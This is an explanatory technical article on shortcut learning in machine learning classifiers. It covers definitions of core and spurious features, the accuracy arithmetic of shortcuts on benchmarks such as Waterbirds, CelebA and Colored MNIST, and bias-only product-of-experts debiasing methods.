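# Core and spurious features: how theories of shortcut learning split the input, and what follows for accuracy and debiasing

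## Core parts, spurious parts and three kinds of independence

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine learning model bases its predictions on something that merely accompanies the right answer in its training data. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) give the standard example in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, where they trained a neural network to sort photographs into waterbirds and landbirds. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds appeared against water and 95% of the landbirds against land. On new images with the same mix of backgrounds, the network was right 97.3% of the time. On the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, it was right only 60.0% of the time, because it had learned to rely on the background as well as the bird.

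*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the word "shortcut" for decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions. Older names for much the same problem include dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect, the latter named after a horse that seemed to understand questions but took its cues from the questioners' faces.

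Theories of shortcut learning usually begin by splitting the input in two. Let X be the input, such as an image, and Y the label the model should predict. The core part, C, is the component of X whose relation to Y should hold wherever people use the model. The spurious part, S, also called the shortcut, predicts Y in the training data, but its relation to Y can change. In the bird example, C is the bird and S is the background. C and S can also overlap within an image. In a portrait, for example, hair colour can be C and gender S, and both show in many of the same pixels.

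### Groups and measures

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation, minimises the average loss over the training examples, where the loss grows as a prediction departs from the label. Any feature that lowers this average is useful, whether it belongs to C or to S.

In-distribution test data come from the same source as the training data, while in shifted data the relation between S and Y has changed. Only shifted data can expose a shortcut. For example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a network on a toy task, telling stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the training images, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared in other positions, because it had learned to use location instead of shape.

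A group is one combination of label and spurious attribute, so the bird task has four. Examples are aligned when the spurious part agrees with the label as it usually does in training (a gull at sea), and conflicting when it does not (a gull in a forest). Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any group:

worst-group accuracy = min over groups g of P(prediction = Y | group g)

*Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, a survey by Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), lists two measures related to this one, the plain average of the group accuracies and the accuracy on the conflicting groups alone. All three exist because average accuracy on in-distribution data hides the failure. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images in the bird task show a waterbird on land, so a model that got all 56 wrong would lose little more than one percentage point of average accuracy.

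### Three datasets

Sagawa and colleagues built the bird dataset, Waterbirds, from a collection of photographs that records each bird's species and outline. They labelled seabirds and waterfowl as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds. They then cut out each bird and pasted it onto a water background (ocean or lake) or a land background (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the test set, they split each class evenly between the two kinds of background so that the rare groups would have enough images to measure. Their average accuracy weights each group by its share of the training data, so it is an in-distribution figure even though the test images are balanced.

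CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits, not composites. The label is whether the person is blond, and the spurious attribute is gender. Of the 162,770 training images, 1,387 show blond men. With ordinary training, Sagawa and colleagues got 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% on the worst group.

Colored MNIST is the most artificial of the three, and the easiest to reason about. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) introduced it as a variation on MNIST, a set of grey images of handwritten digits. The construction has three steps:

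1. Give each image a preliminary label: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip a random 25% of these labels. The result is Y.
3. Colour the image red if Y is 1 and green if Y is 0, but use the wrong colour at a rate that depends on the environment.

An environment is a source of data with its own relation between S and Y. The colour is wrong for 20% of images in one training environment, 10% in the other, and 90% in the test environment. A rule based on the digit alone is right about 75% of the time in every environment. A rule based on colour alone is right 80% or 90% of the time in training and 10% at test. Ordinary training produced 87.4% accuracy in the training environments and 17.1% at test. A network trained on grey versions of the images reached 73.0% at test.

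### Independence given the label

Two quantities are independent when learning one of them leaves the probabilities of the other unchanged. They are conditionally independent given a third quantity when this holds after one has sorted the examples by that third quantity. The first training environment of Colored MNIST provides an example. Scaled to 2,000 images, half with each label, its expected counts are:

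| Label | Digit | Red | Green | Share red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 to 9 | 600 | 150 | 80% |
| 1 | 0 to 4 | 200 | 50 | 80% |
| 0 | 5 to 9 | 50 | 200 | 20% |
| 0 | 0 to 4 | 150 | 600 | 20% |

Over the whole table, digit and colour go together: 65% of the high digits are red, against 35% of the low ones. Within label 1 the connection disappears, since 80% of the images are red whatever the digit. The same is true within label 0, at 20%. This is independence given the label:

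P(C, S | Y) = P(C | Y) × P(S | Y), or in short C ⊥ S | Y.

Many theoretical models assume this condition. For example, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, generated artificial data by drawing the core features based on the label alone and the spurious features based on an attribute that matched the label in 90% of cases. The condition is appealing partly because it simplifies the mathematics, since the evidence from C and the evidence from S then add up on the log-odds scale. Whether real data satisfy it depends on the causal process that generated them.

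Other models do not assume that the core and spurious features are independent within each class. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023), for example, uses core and shortcut features with a correlation of 0.6 within each class.

### Core sufficiency

The table also shows a different condition failing. Consider only the high digits. Of the 650 red ones, 600 have label 1, or 92%. Of the 350 green ones, 150 do, or 43%. Someone who already knows the digit can still learn a good deal about the label from the colour. Core sufficiency rules this out. It requires that, once C is known, S adds nothing about the label:

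P(Y | C, S) = P(Y | C), or in short Y ⊥ S | C.

So Colored MNIST has independence given the label without core sufficiency. The reverse can happen too. Suppose a collection of bird photographs contains three species:

| Bird | Label | On water | On land |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gull | waterbird | 90 | 10 |
| Mallard | waterbird | 50 | 50 |
| Sparrow | landbird | 20 | 180 |

The background helps predict the label, since 140 of the 160 pictures taken on water show waterbirds. But it adds no information about the label once you can see that the bird is a mallard. Core sufficiency holds, and it would still hold if some labels were wrong, as long as the errors didn't depend on the background. Independence given the label fails because, among the waterbirds, 90% of gulls are on water but only 50% of mallards are.

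*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) studies data of this second kind. The label depends only on the core feature, possibly with noise, while the core and spurious features correlate with each other, as boats do with blue backgrounds. The set-up of Hermann and colleagues includes a special case of this. They made the core feature 90% predictive of the label, and their formulas imply that when the within-class correlation is 0.6, a shortcut that is about 78% predictive on its own adds nothing to the core feature.

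Can both conditions hold at once? With two classes and a shortcut that really does predict the label, they can do so only if the core part settles the label completely. Suppose instead that some value c of the core part occurs with both labels. Then

P(S | Y=0) = P(S | c, Y=0) = P(S | c, Y=1) = P(S | Y=1).

The outer two equalities are independence given the label, and the middle one is core sufficiency. Together they make S equally distributed in both classes, so S does not predict the label. A theory that assumes both conditions therefore describes a task in which the shortcut would not improve the predictions of a model that extracted C perfectly. Waterbirds is close to such a task because species determines the label, but Colored MNIST is far from it.

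### Separation

Separation is a property of a model, whereas independence given the label and core sufficiency are properties of data. It requires the model's prediction f(X) to be independent of the spurious part S among examples of the same class, written f(X) ⊥ S | Y. *Beyond Invariance* (2022) states this as a requirement that the prediction should contain "no more information" about the spurious factor than the label gives.

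The separation criterion comes from research on fairness, where S is a protected attribute such as sex. Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, connect it to shifted data, using the diagnosis of pneumonia from chest X-rays as their example. They assume that disease and sex both affect the image, and that only the link between disease and sex changes from one place to another. A model that satisfies separation then has the same expected loss everywhere. This is because the overall loss is a weighted average of the losses on the groups, and the shift changes only the weights of the groups within each class. Separation makes the group losses within each class equal, so changing those weights doesn't change the overall loss.

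A model that gives every image the same score satisfies separation, so equal loss need not be low. A model can also violate separation while ignoring the background. Suppose a classifier uses only the bird, and gives gulls a waterbird score of 0.95 and mallards, which are harder for it to classify, a score of 0.70. In the collection of gulls, mallards and sparrows, its average score for waterbirds is 0.86 on water and 0.74 on land, because the waterbirds on land are mostly mallards. When independence given the label holds, every model that uses only C satisfies separation.

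### Definitions that disagree

Recent papers differ in which of these conditions they use to define a spurious feature. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) define it by a change in distribution, where P(S | Y) differs between training and test but P(C | Y) does not. Their model of the data includes independence given the label. They also assume that the core features are perfectly informative in training, which implies core sufficiency by the argument above. On this account, the learner has difficulty because C is harder to learn than S.

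Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, study how to predict which optimisation algorithm will do best on a given problem. They call a feature spurious if it adds information about the target beyond the core feature during training but not in deployment. Core sufficiency must therefore fail in training and hold in deployment. Bombari and Mondelli require it to hold in the training data, so no pair of features can meet both definitions. Taken literally, Tanaka and colleagues' definition also excludes the colour in Colored MNIST, which remains highly informative in the test environment, although its relationship to the label is reversed.

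*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) requires a core feature to match the label exactly. The digits in Colored MNIST do not, because some labels are flipped. The paper defines a shortcut only relative to another feature and a particular model. Feature A is a shortcut relative to feature B if the model is more prone to wrongly separate examples that differ only in A than examples that differ only in B. The paper proves that if a core feature exists, any model whose accuracy is strictly between zero and one has some shortcut relative to it, so "shortcut" comes close to meaning any source of error.

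*UNMASK* (2026), on text classifiers, does not use a core part. It first identifies any attribute whose presence changes the probability of a label, then tests which of these attributes the model relies on. Webbed feet would count as a spurious sign of a waterbird under the first step alone.

The surveys differ on what makes an attribute spurious. Ye and colleagues define a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label and occurs with more than one class. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) objects that this excludes attributes that match the label perfectly in the training data, which are surely the shortcuts models are most likely to learn. It instead counts an attribute as spurious if it is irrelevant to the intended task. If the task were to recognise habitats, the water would be relevant and the bird spurious. The original CelebA setup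 treated hair colour as the core feature and gender as the spurious one, and Barsbey and colleagues reverse these roles.

Most researchers seem to work without a formal definition of a spurious correlation. Statisticians use "spurious" to mean non-causal, but Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, read a first sample of 65 papers and found very few that relied on a causal definition. Researchers objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, failed to generalise, would not be used by a human, or did harm. These objections often apply together. All four apply to a pneumonia classifier that relied on a metal token that hospital technicians place in the corner of an X-ray. But Bell and Wang also give a case where the statistical and practical meanings differ. The range of the tides correlates with the brightness of the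 night because both depend on the moon, so the correlation is spurious in the statistical sense, but a model that used it to predict tides might do fairly well.

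## What a shortcut gains and costs in accuracy

When the core part C and the spurious part S are independent given the label, the best possible classifier has an exact formula. The formula shows when using a shortcut raises accuracy, and how much accuracy the classifier loses once the shortcut's relation to the label changes.

### Adding the evidence

The formula comes from Bayes' rule. With two classes, 1 and 0, the odds of label 1 after seeing both parts of the input are

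P(Y=1 | C, S) / P(Y=0 | C, S) = [P(C, S | Y=1) / P(C, S | Y=0)] × [P(Y=1) / P(Y=0)].

Independence given the label splits the first ratio on the right into a ratio for C and a ratio for S. By Bayes' rule again, the ratio for C equals the odds of the label given C, divided by the odds before seeing anything. The same goes for S. Therefore

odds(Y | C, S) = odds(Y | C) × odds(Y | S) / odds(Y).

The logit of a probability p is the logarithm of its odds, log(p/(1−p)). It is zero at 50% and positive above that. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

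logit P(Y | C, S) = logit P(Y | C) + logit P(Y | S) − logit P(Y).

The last term removes one copy of the label's base rate, which the first two terms both include. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) proves this formula and builds a method on it. *Complexity Matters* (2024) derives the shortcut's term for a simple case, where the classes are balanced and the shortcut agrees with the label at rate λ. The best output for a model that sees only the shortcut is then log(λ/(1−λ)) in favour of the label the shortcut indicates.

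If C and S are not independent given the label, the sum of their logits can be badly wrong. Suppose C is right 75% of the time, so its odds are 3 to 1, and S is an exact copy of C. Adding the logits gives odds of 9 to 1, or 90%, but S adds no information, so the correct probability is still 75%.

### A worked example

Suppose the two classes are equally common, the core part indicates the right label 75% of the time, and the shortcut agrees with the label 90% of the time in training. The core part then contributes log 3 (1.10) to the logit, and the shortcut contributes log 9 (2.20).

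| Core part and shortcut | Share of training examples | Logit of the shortcut's label | Probability that the shortcut is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicate the same label | 70% | 2.20 + 1.10 = 3.30 | 96.4% |
| Indicate different labels | 30% | 2.20 − 1.10 = 1.10 | 75.0% |

The best classifier follows the shortcut in both rows, so its accuracy is 90% in distribution, 50% if the shortcut becomes random, and 10% if the shortcut agrees with the label on only 10% of examples. A classifier that uses only the core part scores 75% in all three cases, because the core part is independent of the shortcut given the label and is therefore equally reliable on aligned and conflicting examples. Following the shortcut is thus 15 points more accurate in distribution and 65 points less accurate when agreement falls to 10%.

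An experiment in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* comes close to this example. The core feature was again right 75% of the time, and the shortcut agreed with the label 95% of the time in one training environment, 70% in the other and 10% at test. Averaged over the two training environments, agreement was 82.5%, which is enough to make the shortcut the better guide. Ordinary training scored 9.9% at test, and a method designed to use only stable features scored 74.9%. (A classifier that relearned the reversed shortcut in the test environment could do better than either, at 90%.)

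Now suppose the shortcut agrees with the label only 70% of the time in training. It then contributes 0.85 to the logit, less than the core part's 1.10, so the best classifier always follows the core part. With two yes-or-no features like these, the shortcut determines the decision only if its agreement rate in training is higher than the core part's accuracy.

The shortcut still changes the classifier's confidence. The classifier gives its answer a probability of 87.5% when the core and spurious parts indicate the same label and 56% when they don't. If the shortcut's agreement with the true label then falls to 10%, overall accuracy remains 75%, but accuracy is only 25% on examples where the two parts indicate the same label.

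This matters for training because the usual loss functions depend on confidence as well as decisions. In the example, using the shortcut reduces the average logarithmic loss in training from 0.56 to 0.50 without changing any decision. Ordinary training therefore favours using even a weak shortcut, and a test that measures only accuracy can miss the shortcut's use. When agreement falls to 10%, the loss rises to 0.89, worse than the 0.69 from assigning every label a probability of 50%.

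### The break-even rate

The accuracies above are instances of a general rule. If q is the share of test examples that are aligned, then

accuracy at q = q × (accuracy on aligned examples) + (1 − q) × (accuracy on conflicting examples).

The rule applies to any classifier and does not require independence given the label. It does require that the shift change only how common aligned and conflicting examples are, not what they look like. Accuracy is then linear in q.

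A classifier that always follows the shortcut is right on every aligned example and wrong on every conflicting one, so its accuracy is simply q. It breaks even with the core part when q is 75%. More generally, if a classifier scores a on aligned examples and b on conflicting ones, and the core part alone scores k on both, the break-even rate is

q* = (k − b) / (a − b).

A shift can therefore weaken a shortcut without making it harmful. If agreement falls from 90% to 80%, following the shortcut is still 5 points more accurate than using the core part alone. This may explain why ordinary training often gets the highest shifted accuracy, despite the many methods proposed for avoiding spurious features, and why models that do better in distribution generally do better on shifted data too. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line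 Misspecified?*, argue that these results occur because many popular benchmarks don't contain the harmful kind of shift they are meant to test.

Averaging can also hide the harm. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the positive relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy can result from pooling different kinds of shifted examples. This can happen because, by the accuracy rule, using the shortcut raises a model's accuracy on a test set with enough aligned examples, even if the model fails on nearly all the conflicting ones.

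Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data together with irrelevant features can make in-distribution and shifted accuracy negatively correlated. In the worked example, switching from the core part to the shortcut also raises accuracy from 75% to 90% in distribution but lowers it from 75% to 10% on reversed data.

Using the break-even rate requires some advance knowledge of the shift, which unlabelled test data may not provide. In simulations, *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) compared a predictor that kept a variable X with one that dropped it. Keeping X was better when the shift affected another variable, and dropping it was better when a large shift affected X itself. But the two shifts could produce exactly the same distribution of observed inputs. In that case, the paper's adaptive method, which used those inputs to decide whether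 to keep X, had an error between those of the two fixed predictors.

Similar arithmetic applies when a model predicts a number instead of a class. Tanaka and colleagues used features of optimisation problems to predict how often one algorithm would beat another. They then stretched and compressed the scale on which each problem's solutions are scored, without changing their ranking. Both algorithms use only the ranking, so the correct predictions stayed the same. With all the features, the model's R², the share of variation it explained, was 0.85 on the original problems and 0.23 on the transformed ones. With only the features that the transformation leaves unchanged, R² was 0.45 on both. If the error on a mixed test set is the weighted average of the errors on the two kinds of problem, these figures imply that the full model is better until roughly 65% of the problems are transformed.

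### Two continuous features

Features in real data usually vary by degree. Suppose the core feature C is normally distributed within each class, with variance 1 and a mean of +1 in one class and −1 in the other. The spurious feature S also has variance 1, but its means are +2 and −2, so it separates the classes more clearly. The classes are balanced, and C and S are independent given the label.

The logit from C is 2C and the logit from S is 4S. Their sum is positive when C + 2S is positive, so the best classifier gives the shortcut twice the weight of the core feature. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) proves the general result that, in a Gaussian model, the optimal classifier uses unstable features because they are informative.

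In the positive class, C + 2S has a mean of 1 + 4 = 5 and a standard deviation of √5. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the accuracies are:

- both features, in distribution: Φ(5/√5) = 98.7%
- both features, with the shortcut reversed: Φ((1 − 4)/√5) = 9.0%
- the core feature alone: Φ(1) = 84.1%

The shortcut raises accuracy by about 15 points in distribution, much as in the earlier example, and lowers it by 75 points when its correlation with the label reverses. The break-even rate is 84%, higher than in that example. If S stops depending on the label and becomes noise around zero, accuracy is 67%, well below the level with the core feature alone, because the classifier still weights S twice as heavily as the core feature.

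*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) uses the same model to find the single linear classifier with the best worst-group accuracy. If C has weight 1 and S has weight w, accuracy is Φ((1 + 2w)/√(1 + w²)) on aligned examples and Φ((1 − 2w)/√(1 + w²)) on conflicting examples. Any nonzero w pushes one of these below Φ(1), so the best classifier drops the shortcut S and has 84.1% accuracy on every group.

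Garg and colleagues compare this with using one classifier for aligned examples and another for conflicting ones, each with 98.7% accuracy. They use the 14.6-point gap to argue for a model with separate branches. But the comparison favors the separate classifiers because it assumes that each example reaches the right one. Anyone who knows that a photograph is a conflicting example and shows water can already infer that the bird is a landbird. As Garg and colleagues acknowledge, how much of the gap a real system can close therefore depends on how well it can sort examples without knowing their labels.

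### Correlation strength and separability

Every training example in the Gaussian case above was aligned. In *On the Effect of Key Factors in Spurious Correlation*, Wang and Wang (2024) study what happens when some are not. Their core and spurious features are Gaussian and independent given the label, and the shortcut agrees with the label in a fraction ζ of training examples. They describe each feature by its separability, m, which is the square of the mean for a single feature with variance 1. In the case above, m is 1 for the core feature and 4 for the shortcut.

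They derive the accuracy of the best linear classifier from ζ and the two separabilities. Their result has the same form as the accuracy rule, and they prove that test accuracy is linear in the agreement rate at test. They also prove that the best classifier relies more on the shortcut as ζ rises, provided the shortcut is not far more separable than the core feature. (For a core feature with m = 1, the limit for the shortcut is about 10.7.) Beyond that limit, and with ζ close to 1, several classifiers can be optimal while relying on the shortcut to different degrees.

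Their formula gives these results for the Gaussian example. The second column is the best weight on S when C has weight 1.

| Agreement in training | Weight on shortcut | Accuracy in distribution | Accuracy at 50% agreement | Accuracy at 10% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 70% | 0.17 | 85.7% | 82.4% | 75.7% |
| 90% | 0.53 | 91.7% | 72.2% | 52.8% |
| 95% | 0.89 | 94.6% | 63.0% | 35.0% |
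| 99% | 1.79 | 97.8% | 54.6% | 19.2% |
| 100% | 2.00 | 98.7% | 53.9% | 18.0% |

A few conflicting examples in training make a large difference to test accuracy. Reducing agreement in training from 99% to 95% raises accuracy on test data with 50% agreement by more than 8 points, while reducing it from 70% to 50% adds less than 2. Wang and Wang prove a bound with a similar pattern. For a small change of a given size in the training agreement ζ, test accuracy changes by at most a constant times 1/(ζ(1 − ζ)), which is 4 when ζ is 50% and about 101 when ζ is 99%. This is only an upper limit, but it suggests that collecting conflicting examples is most useful when the data contain hardly any.

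Separability can matter just as much. In another of their calculations, agreement was 99.9% in training and 50% at test. With a separability m of 2 for the core feature and 5 for the shortcut, test accuracy was 52.8%. Raising the core feature's separability to 5 increased accuracy to 82.7%, and then lowering the shortcut's to 2 increased it to 97.0%. The core feature alone would have scored about 92% in the first case and 99% in the other two, so the shortcut reduced accuracy most when the core feature was less separable.

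These theorems cover only linear classifiers. When 10% of the training examples conflict, even the clearest possible background favors one class by only 9 to 1, so its contribution to the logit should level off at 2.20. In a linear classifier, the contribution of S instead keeps growing with S.

Wang and Wang nevertheless found that the formula described neural networks well. They trained networks on versions of Waterbirds and of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and estimated the two separabilities from the accuracies at ζ = 0.9 and ζ = 0.999. The predicted curve closely matched the measured one at other values of ζ. This is good evidence for the shape of the curve but weaker evidence for the model behind it, because the separabilities were fitted to the networks' own accuracies and so could also reflect any overuse of the shortcut by the networks.

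### When the core part settles the label

So far, the core part has predicted the label imperfectly, and the shortcut has added information. If the core part fully determines the label, its logit is infinite, and adding the shortcut's finite logit changes nothing. A model that uses only the core part then loses no accuracy in distribution.

In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) draw a closely related distinction, calling core features fully informative when core sufficiency holds and partially informative when it doesn't, as in Colored MNIST. They argue that core features are fully informative in most datasets labelled by people, since someone who labels a digit looks at its shape and ignores its colour. Blurred objects are an exception, because the labeller may use the background to guess what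 they are.

A shortcut that adds no information can still cause errors. In an example from Ahuja and colleagues, the core feature and the shortcut are each 0 or 1 in training. The core feature always equals the label, and the shortcut usually does. Any linear rule that gives the core feature more weight than the shortcut, with a suitable threshold, makes no training errors. Suppose the weights are 1 and 0.5 and the threshold is 0.75. If the shortcut takes the value −1 at test, the rule gives an example with core feature 1 a score of 0.5 and misclassifies it. Only the rule that ignores the shortcut is safe, but its training accuracy is the same as that of the others.

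*Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) reports a loss of this kind in a task whose core features were enough to classify every example. It used a max-margin classifier, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. As agreement in training rose from 50% to 100%, the classifier's shifted accuracy fell steadily. Barsbey and colleagues count tasks with a perfectly informative core part and an imperfect shortcut among "the most canonical cases" in the field. Any explanation of lost accuracy in such tasks has to involve the learner. For instance, the learner may tend to learn the shortcut first, which *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves for one simple network.

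Hermann and colleagues separate the two explanations by defining shortcut bias as a model's reliance on the shortcut minus the optimal classifier's reliance on it. In the worked example with 90% agreement, a model that always follows the shortcut has no bias in this sense, even though it scores 10% on the reversed data.

In practice the distinction also depends on how much of the core part a model can extract. Species determines the label in Waterbirds, but a network may not recognise every species. If the label it predicts from the bird is right 90% of the time and the background agrees with the true label 95% of the time, the background adds information to what the network has extracted, and using it can raise accuracy in distribution.

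## Dividing the shortcut out with a bias-only model

When the core and spurious parts are independent given the label, the shortcut contributes its own factor to the odds of each label. Anyone who can estimate that factor can divide it out. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) built a training method on this idea in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*. They first fit a bias-only model, which predicts the label from the spurious part alone, and then train the main model to supply the evidence that the bias-only model lacks. The method needs no data from the shifted test set, but its user has to know what the shortcut is.

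### The derivation

Clark and colleagues derive the formula for combining the two kinds of evidence in five lines, for any number of labels. Written with C and S, they are:

1. P(Y | X) = P(Y | C, S)
2. ∝ P(Y | C) × P(S | Y, C)
3. = P(Y | C) × P(S | Y)
4. = P(Y | C) × P(Y | S) × P(S) / P(Y)
5. ∝ P(Y | C) × P(Y | S) / P(Y)

The sign ∝ means "equal up to a factor that is the same for every label". Rescaling the probabilities to sum to one removes this factor.

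Line 1 splits the input into its two parts, and line 2 applies Bayes' rule with C held fixed. Line 3 drops C from the second factor, which requires C and S to be independent given the label. That condition fails in the collection of gulls, mallards and sparrows, where dropping C would give 70% on water for both gulls and mallards, instead of 90% for gulls and 50% for mallards. Line 4 applies Bayes' rule again, and line 5 drops P(S), which is the same for every label.

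In practice, Clark and colleagues also leave out the division by P(Y), the base rate of each label, for a different reason in each kind of task. In one, the labels were equally common. In question answering, the labels are positions in a passage, and the bias-only model could not easily learn their base rates. In the third, questions about images, they wanted to remove the base rates anyway.

Leaving out P(Y) changes the main model's best output to P(Y | C) / P(Y), rescaled to sum to 1. This is the prediction it would make if all labels were equally common. Suppose 80% of the training photographs show landbirds. If a bird is too blurred to identify, the probability of a landbird given C is 80%, but the main model's best output is 50%. That is a drawback if landbirds are as common where people use the model as they are in the training data.

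### Training on the product

The procedure has four steps:

1. Train the bias-only model on the spurious part. It gives each label a probability b.
2. Freeze it, so that later training cannot change it.
3. Train the main model, which sees the whole input and gives each label a probability p. Compute the loss from the product of the two, softmax(log p + log b), where softmax rescales the results to sum to one.
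4. Discard the bias-only model and use the main model alone.

A combination that multiplies the probabilities of several models is a product of experts.

In the earlier example, the core part is right 75% of the time and the shortcut 90%. The bias-only model gives odds of 9 to 1 for the shortcut's label. To make the product correct, the main model must contribute odds of 3 to 1 for the label the core part indicates. Used alone, the main model then makes the same predictions as a classifier that uses only the core part.

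The main model's input still contains the shortcut, because removing it is usually impossible. Only the loss discourages the model from using it. If both models relied on a shortcut that is right 90% of the time, the product would count the same evidence twice and give the shortcut's prediction 98.8% confidence, which raises the loss.

### Which examples teach the main model

The gradient of the loss shows how strongly each example changes the main model. With two classes, let m be the main model's logit for the correct label and w the bias-only model's. The loss on the example is log(1 + e^−(m+w)), and its derivative with respect to m is

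−(1 − σ(m + w)),

where σ turns a logit back into a probability. The size of the push is therefore the probability that the product still gives to the wrong label. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, give the general version. With many classes, the gradient for each label is scaled by the difference between the target (1 for the correct label, 0 for the others) and the product's probability.

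Before the main model has learned anything, m = 0. If the bias-only model gives the correct label a probability of 90%, the push is 0.10. If it is undecided, the push is 0.50, the same as in ordinary training. If it gives the correct label only 10%, the push is 0.90, so this conflicting example counts nine times as much as the aligned one.

These weights cancel the benefit of learning the shortcut. When 90% of examples are aligned, the aligned examples push the main model towards the shortcut with a total force of 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.09, and the conflicting examples push it away with an equal force of 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.09. In ordinary training the two forces would be 0.45 and 0.05.

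The balance depends on the bias-only model having the right confidence. Suppose it assigns 99% probability to the shortcut's label when the shortcut is right only 90% of the time. The conflicting examples then outweigh the aligned ones, and the main model learns to favor the other label. Without other evidence, its best output for the shortcut's label would be about 8% instead of 50%.

This method also makes some training data less useful. Aligned examples contain birds as well as backgrounds, but the main model learns less about birds from them when the bias-only model already gets the answer right. Clark and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that an ideal method would make the main model solve those examples by other means, but they did not have such a method.

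### Tests with an artificial shortcut

Clark and colleagues ran controlled tests on natural language inference. In this task a model reads a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. They took MNLI, a large collection of such sentence pairs, and put a token ("0", "1" or "2") at the start of each hypothesis. Each token stood for one of the three labels. The bias-only model saw only this token, and in the shifted test set the token was random. There were three versions:

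- **Indicator:** the token matches the label 80% of the time.
- **Excluder:** the token matches the label only 3% of the time, so it usually rules one label out.
- **Dependent:** the token's reliability depends on a second token at the end of the hypothesis. In 80% of examples the ending is "0" and the first token is right 90% of the time. In the rest, the ending is "1" and the first token is random.

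Dependent violates independence given the label, because the second token is in the part of the input that the bias-only model does not see. The table lists accuracy on shifted data first, then on in-distribution data.

| Test | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Product | Learned-mixin | Learned-mixin with penalty | Unbiased training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | 69.36 / 86.49 | 75.44 / 82.74 | 76.27 / 81.32 | 76.29 / 81.35 | 76.77 / 77.65 | 78.94 / 78.94 |
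| Excluder | 68.06 / 83.56 | 70.36 / 83.29 | 77.33 / 80.41 | 77.80 / 78.86 | 77.90 / 78.57 | 78.94 / 78.94 |
| Dependent | 63.23 / 87.90 | 69.81 / 85.50 | 71.85 / 84.98 | 75.75 / 77.70 | 75.79 / 76.65 | 78.86 / 78.86 |

Unbiased training uses random tokens from the start and serves as an upper bound. Reweighting, a simpler method, multiplies each example's loss by one minus the bias-only model's probability for the correct label. It had little effect in Excluder, where that probability was about 50% for nearly every example, so all the weights were similar.

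The product model closed 72% of the gap between ordinary and unbiased training in Indicator and 85% in Excluder, but only 55% in Dependent. Even in Indicator, it did not remove the shortcut completely. Both test sets contain the same sentences, so a model that ignored the token would score about the same on each, but the product model scored 5 points higher when the token was informative. In Dependent, the difference was 13 points.

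The failure in Dependent occurs because the bias-only model doesn't receive the hypothesis's ending as input. Averaged over both endings, the first token's label is correct about 79% of the time, so the bias-only model always gives that label a probability of about 79%. This is far too high when the hypothesis ends in "1". The main model does receive the ending, and it lowers the training loss by cancelling the bias-only model's contribution. At test time, the main model still makes this correction even though the bias-only model is gone. For hypotheses ending in "1", it gave the token's label an average probability of 22.5%, when the correct probability was 33%.

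By the same arithmetic, the main model should favour the token's label when the hypothesis ends in "0", because the token is then right 90% of the time and the bias-only model gives that label a probability of only 79%. When the assumption fails, the main model that does best in training uses the shortcut, favouring the token's label after one ending and disfavouring it after the other.

### Learned-mixin

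Clark and colleagues responded with learned-mixin, which lets the main model decide how much weight the bias-only model gets on each example. The combined prediction becomes

softmax(log p + g(x) log b),

where g(x) is a number that the main model computes from its last hidden layer. It cannot be negative. With g(x) = 1 the formula is the plain product, and with g(x) = 0 the bias-only model has no influence.

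In Dependent, g was almost 0 when the hypothesis ended in "1" and averaged 1.91 otherwise. The main model no longer had to cancel anything. For hypotheses ending in "1", it gave the token's label a probability of 34.5%, close to the correct 33%. Accuracy on shifted data rose from 71.85% to 75.75%.

But the extra freedom also lets the main model learn the shortcut itself and set g to zero everywhere, which turns the procedure back into ordinary training. To prevent this, Clark and colleagues add a penalty to the loss proportional to the entropy of softmax(g(x) log b). This entropy is highest when g is zero, because all labels are then equally likely, so the penalty discourages values of g that leave the bias-only model with little effect on the prediction.

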